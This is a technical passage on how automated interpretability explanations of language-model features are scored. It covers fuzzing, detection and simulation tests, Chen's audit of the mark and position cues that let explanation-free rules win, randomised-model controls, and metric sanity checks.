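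The solved football example does not match the newer design. Both of its incorrect items mark the wrong words in passages about football, so the prompt demonstrates a harder task than the one in the test. Random marks on text where the feature is inactive can cause a separate problem, since their number or position may reveal the answer even if the scorer ignores the text.

"Fuzzing" can also mean a different procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies how much scores change when researchers vary settings such as which excerpts are sampled. In its version of fuzzing, the scorer sees text with some tokens masked and predicts whether the original tokens would activate the feature. The score is the chance that an activating token gets a higher prediction than a non-activating one. Scores from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

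### What a highlight gives away

In simulation, the scorer has to find the active tokens in an excerpt, whereas in fuzzing, possible active tokens are already marked and the scorer only has to accept or reject the marking. This makes the task manageable for smaller models, but it also lets labels pass that would fail if the scorer had to find the tokens itself.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B labeled as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The label scored 0.90 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature fires on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in a sentence about correct syntax. The scorer correctly accepted these words as linking verbs when they were marked, but without the marks it rejected both passages. It also accepted unmarked passages where the feature does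 not fire, such as one about preventing larger problems "down the road".

The arithmetic of common words explains why this kind of label does better in fuzzing. Suppose that a label fits a share $q$ of the tokens in ordinary text, independently of one another. On a silent excerpt of $n$ tokens with $k$ random marks, a scorer that applies the label faithfully gives a false alarm with probability

$$\text{detection: } 1-(1-q)^n \qquad\qquad \text{fuzzing: } q^k$$

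Detection is a more informative test than fuzzing when a label identifies the right type of word but gives almost no information about when the feature fires on it. If such a label fits 5% of tokens, a 32-token excerpt on which the feature doesn't fire contains at least one match 81% of the time, while a single randomly marked token is a match 5% of the time. Even if the scorer accepts every activating excerpt, its balanced accuracy is therefore about 0.60 in detection and 0.98 in fuzzing.

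A feature for web addresses, labeled "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer is given either a marked piece of a URL or a marked word that is probably not part of one. In simulation, it has to predict which parts of the URL activate the feature, and the label doesn't include that information.

A simple case gives a similar simulation score. Suppose all the excerpts are 32 tokens long, half contain a 20-token URL, and the feature fires on one token of each URL. A scorer that predicts equal activity on every URL token gets a pooled correlation of 0.19, although it never mistakes ordinary text for a URL. In fuzzing, the same scorer would be right on nearly every item.

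Which score is fairer depends on what the researcher wants to know. The URL label is good enough for recognising the kind of text that involves the feature, but it is a poor guide to what the feature computes, because the feature might activate on the question mark before the parameters, a particular parameter name, or something else.

### How far the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for the same 800 labels from four layers of Gemma 2 9B: fuzzing, detection, simulation, embedding and surprisal. The surprisal score measures how much more a label helps a language model predict the words of an activating excerpt than those of a non-activating one.

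They also asked people to rate how well labels fitted particular excerpts, on a four-step scale from "not related" to describing the activation of the tokens. The ratings covered 81 labels and 700 excerpts. The table gives rank correlations.

| Test | With fuzzing | With detection | With simulation | With human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.73 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
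| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing scores agree well with both detection and simulation scores, which agree much less with each other. This fits the design of the tests. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on particular tokens, and simulating a sparse feature mostly means finding the few tokens where it is active. Fuzzing and detection both require yes-or-no answers about correct and incorrect items that differ in subject.

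The choice of incorrect items may explain part of the agreement between fuzzing and detection scores. In July 2024, using only activating text for fuzzing, EleutherAI found no correlation between the two scores for labels written from randomly sampled excerpts. The later correlation is 0.73. The models and features also changed, so the comparison is loose, but a scorer that can reject non-activating text by its subject is performing much the same task in both tests.

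The scorer model also affects the figures. Llama 3.1 70B produced the detection, fuzzing and simulation scores in the table. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the simulation instead, on 100 features, simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75 and its correlation with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Simulation errors by the weaker model therefore probably cause some of the disagreement between the tests.

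Fuzzing correlates best with the human ratings, which are the nearest thing to an outside check, but its lead is small for a sample of 81 labels. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing's correlation and about 0.43 to 0.72 for detection's. The data do not establish that fuzzing correlates with human judgement better than detection does.

The task may also have favoured fuzzing. The top rating applies when a label describes the activation of the tokens, so the raters presumably saw which tokens were active, as a fuzzing scorer does. This scale makes sense mainly for text on which the feature fires. If the raters saw only such text, their ratings are little evidence of whether a label also fits passages where the feature doesn't fire. The label "the word 'stop'" could then get the top rating even if the feature fires on only some uses of the word.

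All of these correlations also compare labels of different features. Features with an obvious pattern tend to get better labels than features without one, so any two sensible tests will agree to some extent. This agreement is useful for finding badly explained features, but it does not show that either test can pick the better of two labels for the same feature, which is what a researcher needs when comparing prompts or explainers.

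Parkhamchuk and Payne ran a harder test of this in *Automating interpretability with agents*. They asked human experts to explain features of Gemma 2 2B using all of Neuronpedia's tools, which let them try their own prompts and amplify the feature. The experts tried to cover edge cases and define each feature's limits. The table gives the average scores on 27 features, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer.

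| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Delphi | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' labels better by their own criteria and conclude that the scorer penalises careful qualifications. The low scores could also mean that some of the experts were wrong about their features, but that is hard to accept for one feature. Delphi's label for it, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 0.975 in detection, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 0.59.

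A score of 0.975 requires the short label to match at least 95% of the activating excerpts. A scorer that applied the expert's label faithfully would accept those excerpts too. It would make extra errors only on silent excerpts that contain "thus far" or "to date", and both phrases are rare in random text. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the scorer handled the longer wording.

Human labels do not always score badly. On 100 features of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that human labels had median scores of 0.75 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B's labels. In simulation, the human labels did better, at 0.36 against 0.29. Whether human labels score well may depend on their wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an automated agent that could test its own hypotheses before writing a label. As they revised its instructions, its labels drifted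 towards Delphi's style, because labels in that style scored well.

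## Audits of test data that can be scored without reading the explanation

A fuzzing program marks the active tokens on activating excerpts and random tokens on the others. If the random marks differ from the real ones in number or position, a scorer can use the difference to find the right answer without reading the explanation.

Chen, who also reanalysed GPT-4's simulation scores, looked for such giveaways in four public pipelines: the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores, EleutherAI's delphi code, the scoring code of *SAEBench*, and OpenAI's 2023 simulation data, where the giveaway is the order of the excerpts. The audit, dated 30 October 2026, keeps the features and explanations unchanged. It measures how well a rule that ignores the explanations scores on each pipeline's test items, and compares the result with language models that read them.

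### The most that marks can reveal

In Chen's audit, an explanation-free rule ignores both the explanation and the text. It may use only the positions of the tokens, the marks on them and which excerpt each token belongs to. An example is "answer yes if the ninth token has a mark".

The best possible score for a rule that uses only the marks depends on how differently the program marks the two kinds of excerpt. Let $S$ be any property of the marks, such as their number or their positions. Let $p_+(S)$ be the share of activating excerpts with that property, and $p_-(S)$ the share of non-activating ones. If a rule says yes to a share $q_+$ of the activating excerpts and $q_-$ of the non-activating ones, its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q_+ - q_-)$. The gap $q_+ - q_-$ is largest when the rule says yes to exactly those values of $S$ that are more common among activating excerpts. It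 then equals the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV}), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_S |p_+(S) - p_-(S)|$$

Suppose activating excerpts have one, two or three marks, in the shares below. They average 1.7 marks, so a careful tester rounds up and puts two on every non-activating excerpt.

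| Number of marks | Activating excerpts | Non-activating excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% |

The distance is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.7, and the bound is 0.85. The rule "yes unless there are exactly two marks" reaches this bound because it is right on 70% of the activating excerpts and all of the non-activating ones. The tester matched the average as closely as whole numbers allow, but the number of marks varies only among the activating excerpts. With four marks on every non-activating excerpt, counting would separate the two kinds perfectly. A rule based on the number of marks is limited to 0.5 only if the two distributions are identical.

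EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing, in 2024, already had this weakness because it put the same number of marks, the average, on every wrongly marked excerpt.

### Excerpts cut around the peak

Neuronpedia stores many fuzzing runs for one SAE, trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 small. Chen drew 500 of the SAE's features at random and collected 1,001 runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about half of them, and Llama 3.1 70B scored all but one of the rest. Each run has 20 activating excerpts and 5 non-activating ones, although Neuronpedia describes the test as using 100 of each. With only five non-activating excerpts, one wrong answer on any of them lowers balanced accuracy by 0.1.

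The program cuts activating excerpts to 17 tokens so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. For instance, one GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia fires on the word "example", and one of its excerpts includes the phrase "a classic example of what must change", with eight tokens on either side of "example". In Chen's sample, 91.3% of activating excerpts peaked on the ninth token.

The rule "yes if the ninth token has a mark" therefore gets almost every activating excerpt right. It also gets the non-activating excerpts right, because their marks rarely fall on that token. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers on the same items. The table compares it with the two main scorers over 500 runs each. In the remaining runs, the rule and the scorer tied.

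| Scorer | Average balanced accuracy | Runs where the rule did better | Runs where the scorer did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.864 | 312 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 | 437 | 23 |

The crop would be a problem for simulation too. A predictor that gives 1 to the centre token of each excerpt and 0 to the rest has a pooled correlation that Chen writes in closed form:

$$r = \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma}$$

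Here $\mu_c$ is the average true activation on centre tokens, $\mu_o$ the average on all other tokens, $\pi$ the share of tokens that are centre tokens, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the activations. The formula does not use the explanation. For a feature that fires with equal strength on the centre token of each of the 20 activating excerpts and nowhere else, $\pi$ is 1/17 and $r$ is 0.89.

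Real features also fire on neighbouring tokens, so the average over the 500 features was 0.732, which is still very high for a simulation score. On the stored excerpts of 49 features, the centre prediction scored 0.720. Jev, the commercial model that rates each token on a fixed scale, scored 0.478 with the real explanations, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386.

### Too many marks on the silent excerpts

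In the rebuilt GPT-2 items, non-activating excerpts have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating ones, although Neuronpedia describes the two proportions as equal.

The difference arises because the code defines an active token in two ways. On an activating excerpt, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. To decide how many marks a non-activating excerpt gets, it counts the tokens with any activation in each activating excerpt, averages the counts and rounds up. If a feature's activations in a typical excerpt are 10, 2, 1 and 1, the activating excerpts get one mark and the non-activating ones get four.

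Chen's count rule classifies an excerpt as activating unless it has exactly as many marks as the feature's non-activating excerpts. It scored 0.969 on the GPT-2 runs. The rule is always right on the non-activating excerpts, so this score implies that about 94% of the activating excerpts had a different number of marks.

The code also resets its random-number generator to the same starting value each time it marks a non-activating excerpt, so all of a feature's non-activating excerpts have marks in the same places.

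### The same problem in other pipelines

Longer excerpts remove the position cue but not the count cue. Neuronpedia's newer runs, on features of Gemma 2 2B, use 127-token excerpts whose peak can fall anywhere. The centre rule scored only 0.552 there, close to guessing. The non-activating excerpts had 19.9 marks on average and the activating ones 9.2. The count rule scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers, and it beat them on 24 of 27 runs and lost on 2. Chen found runs for only 12 Gemma features, so the sample is small.

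Current delphi has a different flaw. It always marks the 25th token of a non-activating excerpt, along with at least one other, while only 4.3% of activating excerpts have a mark on that token. By default, its 32-token excerpts are not centred, and only 2.8% of activating excerpts peak on the 25th token. The rule "yes if the 25th token has no mark" therefore scores 0.978.

The fixed mark may have been meant to remove the position cue. Delphi can produce centred excerpts, in which the peak falls on the 25th token, and marking that token in every non-activating excerpt then hides the difference. But the setting that controls centring works backwards. Setting it to true gives uncentred excerpts, which are delphi's default, and in these the fixed mark creates a position cue. With centring actually on, the score of the rule about the 25th token drops to 0.491, but a rule about the last token scores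 0.994. Chen chose the last-token rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic.

*SAEBench* avoids the mark cues. Its 21-token excerpts are nearly all centred on the peak, with 180 of 200 peaks on the middle token in Chen's rebuild. But Karvonen and colleagues use detection, which shows the scorer shuffled excerpts without marks, so a rule based on marks cannot work. A scorer can still ignore the explanation and get about 71% by always answering no, because the test set has more negative than positive excerpts.

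| Pipeline | Excerpt length | Position rule | Count rule | Stored scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 17 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 127 | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default | 32 | 0.978 | 0.944 | none |
| Delphi, centred | 32 | 0.994 | 0.935 | none |
| *SAEBench* | 21 | no marks | no marks | not measured |

### Test excerpts that the explainer had already seen

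Chen found another fault while rebuilding delphi's items. According to delphi's documentation, a sampler divides a feature's excerpts into a training set, for writing the explanation, and a testing set, for scoring it. In the version Chen ran, the two sets overlapped, and for every feature the explainer had also seen 10 of the 50 activating test excerpts. The code resets the random-number generator to the same value before drawing each set.

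This leak helps explanations that repeat the excerpts they were written from. An explanation that only listed phrases from the explainer's excerpts would match at least those ten excerpts, giving it a recall of 0.2 and, if it had no false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 0.6. A good explanation gains little, because it would match the ten anyway. Nobody has measured how much the overlap raises real scores. To fix the leak, the program only has to remove the explainer's excerpts before it draws the test.

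### How reliable the rebuilt marks are

Neuronpedia's stored runs include each excerpt, its activations and the scorer's answer, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from Neuronpedia's server code, a modified copy of delphi's predecessor. Neuronpedia does not record the exact version, so Chen inferred it. The inference is plausible because the marking logic in the relevant files did not change after November 2024 and the GPT-2 runs date from early 2025.

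A wrong inference about the random-number generator would affect only the positions of the marks on non-activating excerpts. The number of those marks, and all the other marks, follow from the stored activations. Chen therefore recalculated the centre rule's score as if the program had placed the marks on non-activating excerpts uniformly at random, and the average fell from 0.979 to 0.880. This fits a simple estimate that, with 3.6 marks on 17 tokens, the centre token of a non-activating excerpt is marked, and the rule is wrong, about 21% of the time.

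The centre rule's average of 0.880 is still above the scorers' 0.838, but the rule did better on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance (p = 0.16). The claim that the centre rule beats the language models therefore depends on the rebuilt positions. The count rule does not use positions, so its 0.969 is more reliable.

Chen audited the current version of delphi, but the scores that Paulo and colleagues published come from an older branch of the code, kept, according to delphi's documentation, for reproducing the paper. The audit therefore does not establish how many of the published scores have the same problem.

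### Whether the scorers used the cue

A scorer can benefit from these cues only if it detects them. The fuzzing prompt that Paulo and colleagues published contains no hint about the number or position of marks, so a language model would have to infer that a mark on the ninth token means yes.

The most direct evidence would come from items where the cue and the right answer disagree. Chen found only 16 of these per scorer in the stored runs for the first 50 features. Eleven were activating excerpts with no mark on the centre token. The three scorers examined accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them, a share at least as high as for activating excerpts with a marked centre. The other five were non-activating excerpts with a marked centre, and all three scorers rejected every one. The scorers seldom followed the cue, but 16 items are too few to rule out a weak influence.

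The results on the ordinary items also suggest that the three scorers did not rely on the centre mark. A scorer that relied on it would accept nearly every activating excerpt that had one, but the three accepted only 69%, 79% and 76% of them.

Random explanations are a further check, because a scorer that relied only on the marks would do well with any explanation. In fuzzing, the random explanations that Paulo and colleagues tested scored close to chance, so their scorer was not getting its answers from the marks alone. A scorer might still use the marks to settle doubtful cases when the explanation is roughly right, and testing random explanations would not reveal this.

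The count cue is harder to rule out. Across the first 50 features, each scorer tended to be more accurate on features where the count rule did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. One possible reason is that the scorers notice unusual numbers of marks. Another is that features that fire sharply on one token are easier both to explain and to separate by counting. Chen could not distinguish these possibilities and calls the question unsettled.

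Jev's results are also ambiguous. On the first 50 features, the rebuilt marks did not improve its balanced accuracy (0.797 with marks, 0.803 on the same excerpts without them), but they raised its score from 0.893 to 0.949 on a measure that does not depend on the threshold between yes and no. Marks help legitimately in fuzzing by showing the scorer which words to judge, and this comparison cannot separate that help from the cue.

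The risk is clearer for models trained on such data. Chen trained a small text encoder on the stored excerpts of 360 features to predict, given a feature's explanation, which tokens activate it. On 100 other features, it scored 0.526. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438 on the same excerpts, or 83% as much. The model trained with explanations scored only 0.193 on windows cut from ordinary text. A small scorer trained on centred excerpts is likely to learn where activations usually fall, as well as how to apply an explanation.

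### Whether the cue changes the order of features

Researchers often use scores to rank features, and inflation does little harm there if it raises every feature's score equally. Chen tested whether the position cue changes the ranking, and wrote down the criterion before running the analysis. The test compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on two sets of excerpts. One set was Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, and the other was natural windows, Chen's set of fresh web excerpts with the peaks at random positions.

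The cue would be judged to have distorted the ranking if the stored-excerpt scores had a higher rank correlation with the centre prediction's scores than with the natural-window scores, and the difference was clearly larger than chance.

| Jev's scores on stored excerpts, compared with | Rank correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The centre prediction on the same excerpts | 0.512 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
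| Jev's scores on natural windows | 0.732 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

The stored scores tracked the natural-window scores more closely, so the test did not show features being reordered. The scores do partly follow how the excerpts were cropped, since 0.512 is well above zero. But the correlation between the two sets of Jev's scores was still 0.710 after Chen accounted for the centre prediction.

The rank correlation of 0.73 is only partly reassuring, because it means that roughly three out of four pairs of features keep their order. It is also below the limit of about 0.9 that Chen attributes to noise in the scores. Some difference between the two sets of excerpts therefore changes the ranking of features, although it may not be the position cue.

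The test was also not very sensitive. Chen ran the criterion on artificial rankings that mixed the effect of cropping with the natural-window scores. It never flagged harm when cropping made up less than 60% of the mixture, and it flagged harm every time only when cropping made up at least 70%. It would probably have missed a cue that accounted for a third of the ranking.

Jev's average score did fall, from 0.478 on the stored excerpts to 0.331 on natural windows, and it was lower for 44 of the 49 features. Part of the drop may be unrelated to position, because the natural windows are 64 tokens long instead of 17, and half of them are random text, whereas only a fifth of the stored excerpts are non-activating. These results are a reason to avoid directly comparing scores from different pipelines, but they don't measure how much the position cue affects the scores.

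Chen also checked whether the cue changes which explanation of a feature scores highest, using all 105 explanations that Neuronpedia had for the 49 features. The explanation that scored highest on stored excerpts also scored highest on natural windows for 36 features (73%), compared with 48% expected by chance. The top explanation differed for the other 13 features, but this is hard to interpret because it differed about as often between two halves of a single test set.

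### Windows cut at random offsets

Chen's first attempt to remove the position cue only moved it. Chen joined four stored excerpts into one longer passage and recomputed the activations, but the peaks then fell at the centres of the four pieces. A predictor that marked those centres scored 0.496, while Jev scored 0.476 with the explanations.

Natural windows remove it if the peak is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. Chen's first version limited each peak to the positions that the surrounding text allowed, and the peaks clustered at both ends of the windows. Chen discarded that version before scoring it. Checking where the peaks fall is sensible when building such a set.

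In the final version, the centre prediction scored 0.003. Predicting the same position for every feature scored only 0.015, even with the best position chosen after seeing the scores. The table compares the predictors on the same 49 features. Its last column gives the scores on natural windows when each feature gets another feature's explanation.

| Predictor | Stored excerpts | Natural windows | Natural windows, shuffled explanations |
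|---|---|---|---|
| Centre prediction | 0.720 | 0.003 | not applicable |
| Jev | 0.478 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both models scored lower on natural windows, but those scores are much better evidence that the models use the explanations, because almost nothing else can produce them. Chen also compared the models with a stronger baseline, which uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature and averaged 0.171. Jev beat this baseline on 38 of the 49 features, and Llama 3.1 8B beat it on only 25. Llama therefore uses the explanations but does no better than a well-chosen position for each feature.

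Natural windows need correct activations, which depend on including the special token that marks the start of a text. GPT-2's internal state at the first position is unusually large, and this token normally occupies that position. Without it, the first real word does. Chen found that this word's state was then 29.4 times the typical size, and that the word received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation on the excerpt.

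When Chen recomputed activations in this way, their median correlation with the values Neuronpedia stores was 0.082, compared with 0.978 when the token was included. A pipeline that cuts windows at random but leaves out the token would probably create a new position cue, since most of the activity would fall on the first word. Paulo and colleagues start each 256-token batch with the token, and for Gemma they discard the activations on it.

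### Marks drawn from the same distribution

The bound on mark-only rules also suggests a way to fix fuzzing. For each non-activating excerpt, the program can pick a random activating excerpt of the same feature and length and copy its marks to the same positions. The marks on the two kinds of excerpt then have the same distribution, so any rule chosen in advance that uses only the marks has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds and the program copies each activating excerpt's marks to exactly one non-activating excerpt, the rule's balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

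In the earlier example, half of the non-activating excerpts would get one mark, 30% would get two and 20% would get three, so counting marks would no longer help. Copying also works for centred excerpts, because the non-activating ones would have a mark on the centre token as often as the activating ones. Chen derived this method but did not build or score any items with it, so we don't know how real scorers would do on them. Copying would not make the non-activating text harder to reject by its subject.

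Chen recommends that, until pipelines change, testers publish the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation next to each scorer's score. This needs no model calls, because the rules use only positions and marks that the program already has. Testers should choose the set of rules before they see the data. With five non-activating excerpts per feature, some rule will usually beat 0.5 by chance, and taking the best of many rules makes the comparison too harsh on the scorer.

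The comparison would change how a reader interprets a published score. Neuronpedia lists an average score of 89 for one explanation from the audited SAE, "structured data formats or code snippets". That looks excellent compared with the 50 expected from guessing, but it would look ordinary if the items came from runs in which counting the marks gives a score of about 97.

Under Chen's standard, a score is evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation on the same items, and if a shuffled explanation lowers the scorer to that rule's level or below. Jev's 0.331 on natural windows meets both conditions. The stored GPT-2 fuzzing runs fail the first, but that doesn't mean their scorers ignored the explanations. A model that used the explanation to judge every item and was right 90% of the time would also fail, because the rule gets 0.979 on those items.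 This failure is a reason to replace the items before drawing conclusions about the explanations.

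## Controls with known answers and harder non-activating text

Researchers know in advance that a shuffled explanation, which was written for a different feature, should score no better than guessing. Other controls use an untrained model or a correct explanation that has been deliberately damaged. Random non-activating excerpts rarely contain near misses, which can make a test too easy, so some researchers have tried harder text.

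### Wrong labels and untrained features

Paulo and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they gave the scorer random labels. In the other, they used an untrained SAE with random weights, so each of its features responds to an arbitrary direction in the model's internal state. The table gives the median scores, with the range of the middle half of the features in brackets.

| Condition | Fuzzing | Detection |
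|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Untrained SAE, labels from the explainer | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Trained SAE, labels from the explainer | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

The median score with random labels is close to 0.5, which rules out a scorer that gets its answers without using the label. But the scores vary more than they would if the scorer were guessing. A scorer that flipped a coin for each of 200 items would score between about 0.48 and 0.52 half the time. Some wrong labels therefore help or hurt the scorer, perhaps because they happen to describe a kind of text that is common in one group of excerpts. A score of 0.57 for a single feature is weak evidence for its label, since about a quarter of random labels score at least as high.

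The untrained SAE also tests whether an explainer that sees 40 excerpts could pass by finding some pattern in any collection of text. In the BERT study of 2021, readers saw patterns in most sets of top sentences for random mixtures of neurons. Here the explainer's labels for arbitrary directions barely beat random labels on fresh excerpts, so a pattern that only seems to be there does not earn a high score.

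### Models that have learned nothing

An untrained SAE is a weak control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs and randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions.

| Version | Weights and inputs |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
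| Randomised | Every weight matrix redrawn at random, with the original mean and variance |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained vectors for each token kept |
| Step 0 | The weights from before training began |
| Control | The trained model, with a new random vector in place of each token every time the token occurs |

They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the explanations, and measured fuzzing by AUROC, the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5. The curves for the trained and randomised models were similar at every model size, while the control did much worse. In the largest model, the trained version's scores fell in the later layers.

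The result held when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and when they varied the SAE's size and sparsity. On the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE so small that it reconstructed the model's state poorly still got similar explanation scores. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that features from a small model with shuffled weights got a higher median score than features from the real model.

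One feature from a step-0 model suggests why. It fires on the word "papers", whether the passage is about abrasive papers, essays for sale or vehicle documents. A model with random weights still turns the same token into much the same vector each time, so an SAE can find a direction for "papers" even though the model has learned nothing. The control gives "papers" a new vector each time it occurs, and the scores collapse.

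Random weights can also preserve more than single tokens. Suppose that a token's vector is a sum of a few ingredients out of many, $x = Dz$, where $z$ holds the amounts (mostly zero) and $D$ the direction of each ingredient. A fixed random matrix $W$ then gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which contains the same few ingredients in new directions, and an SAE may recover them. Heap and colleagues show in small simulations that random networks might also make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

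If a feature fires on every "papers", the label "the word 'papers'" is correct and deserves its high score. No non-activating excerpt contains the word, so a scorer that applies the label correctly makes no mistakes. But a trained model's feature for "stop" after "don't" would get almost the same score with the label "the word 'stop'", because random non-activating excerpts seldom contain "stop". Scores against random text therefore do little to distinguish a feature that depends on context from one that depends on a single token.

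Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the models. They took the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, computed the share $p_t$ of the total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$, and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With base-2 logarithms, a feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 16 different tokens has an entropy of 4. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay lower in the randomised ones. In the largest randomised models, features that fired on many different tokens usually scored badly, whereas the trained model had some features with both high entropy and high scores. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average scores cannot prove that an SAE has found learned computations.

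Tests can also detect single-token features directly. EleutherAI took GPT-2 features whose strongest activity fell on 20 or fewer distinct tokens, and put each of these tokens among 19 random ones. A feature that still fired in most of these strings did not depend on context. In a sample of 1,000 features, the early layers had a substantial share of such features. This check needs no scorer, and a researcher could use it to report scores for single-token features separately.

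### Correct explanations with deliberate damage

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scoring formulas instead of the models. They started with a correct explanation, expressed as a list of which inputs contain the concept. They imitated an explanation that is too narrow by deleting each positive label with a probability of one half, and one that is too broad by adding positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels had doubled. A sound metric should give the altered labels a lower score. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of neurons, both on real neurons in image and language models and on simulated ideal ones.

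The table shows how often the score dropped on real neurons for seven of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | After deleting half the labels | After doubling the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
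| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The other metrics that passed were cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which ranks explanations in the same order as F1.

A test on top-activating inputs alone measures recall, and recall did not fall for any neuron when the number of labels doubled. A mixed test, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, fixed part of the problem. However, the correlation formula failed on this sample, though it passed when computed on all inputs.

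The failure of balanced accuracy follows from the arithmetic of rare features. If a concept is present in a share $\pi$ of inputs, doubling the labels puts false positives on a share $\pi/(1-\pi)$ of the silent inputs. Balanced accuracy then falls from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{\pi}{2(1-\pi)}$$

For the hypothetical stop feature, which fires in 1 excerpt in 10,000, balanced accuracy drops by 0.00005. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the feature is. The drop in balanced accuracy is detectable only if the concept occurs in at least 0.2% of inputs.

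Switching the metric to F1 would not fix a test that uses the same excerpts. If 100 random non-activating excerpts produce no false positives, precision on the test set is 1 and so is F1. The metrics that pass do so on inputs sampled without favouring the strongest activations, which requires a very large sample when the feature is rare.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every neuron with its correct explanation and with many wrong ones, then measured how well each metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation on all inputs did best, at 0.88, followed by balanced accuracy at 0.80, recall at 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random inputs at 0.66. Some of the drop in correlation with top-and-random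 inputs may come from using 50 inputs instead of the whole dataset.

The results were essentially the same when the researchers replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, which may better resemble the mistakes that real explanations make. Passing these tests is still only a minimum requirement. The tests use true labels, so the results don't include any of the errors that a language-model scorer would add.

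### Sentences built to catch each kind of error

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests explanations for precision and recall, using text that did not come from OpenAI's protocol. It covers 300 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, and it uses one set of sentences to test precision and another to test recall.

To test for false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one in a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron fired. To test for misses, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the explanation. By their own check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and they removed the invalid ones.

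The explanations had an average F1 of 0.56, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0, so the 0.56 reflects information about the neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. F1 correlated at −0.1 with OpenAI's scores, but those scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with.

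A second baseline shows how extra flexibility can hide a bad explanation. The researchers trained a small classifier to combine the activations of several neurons into one prediction.

| Neurons combined | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with matching explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

With 16 neurons, choosing them by their explanations made little difference. Scoring groups of features with a trained classifier needs this control, because the classifier can find the concept in almost any group.

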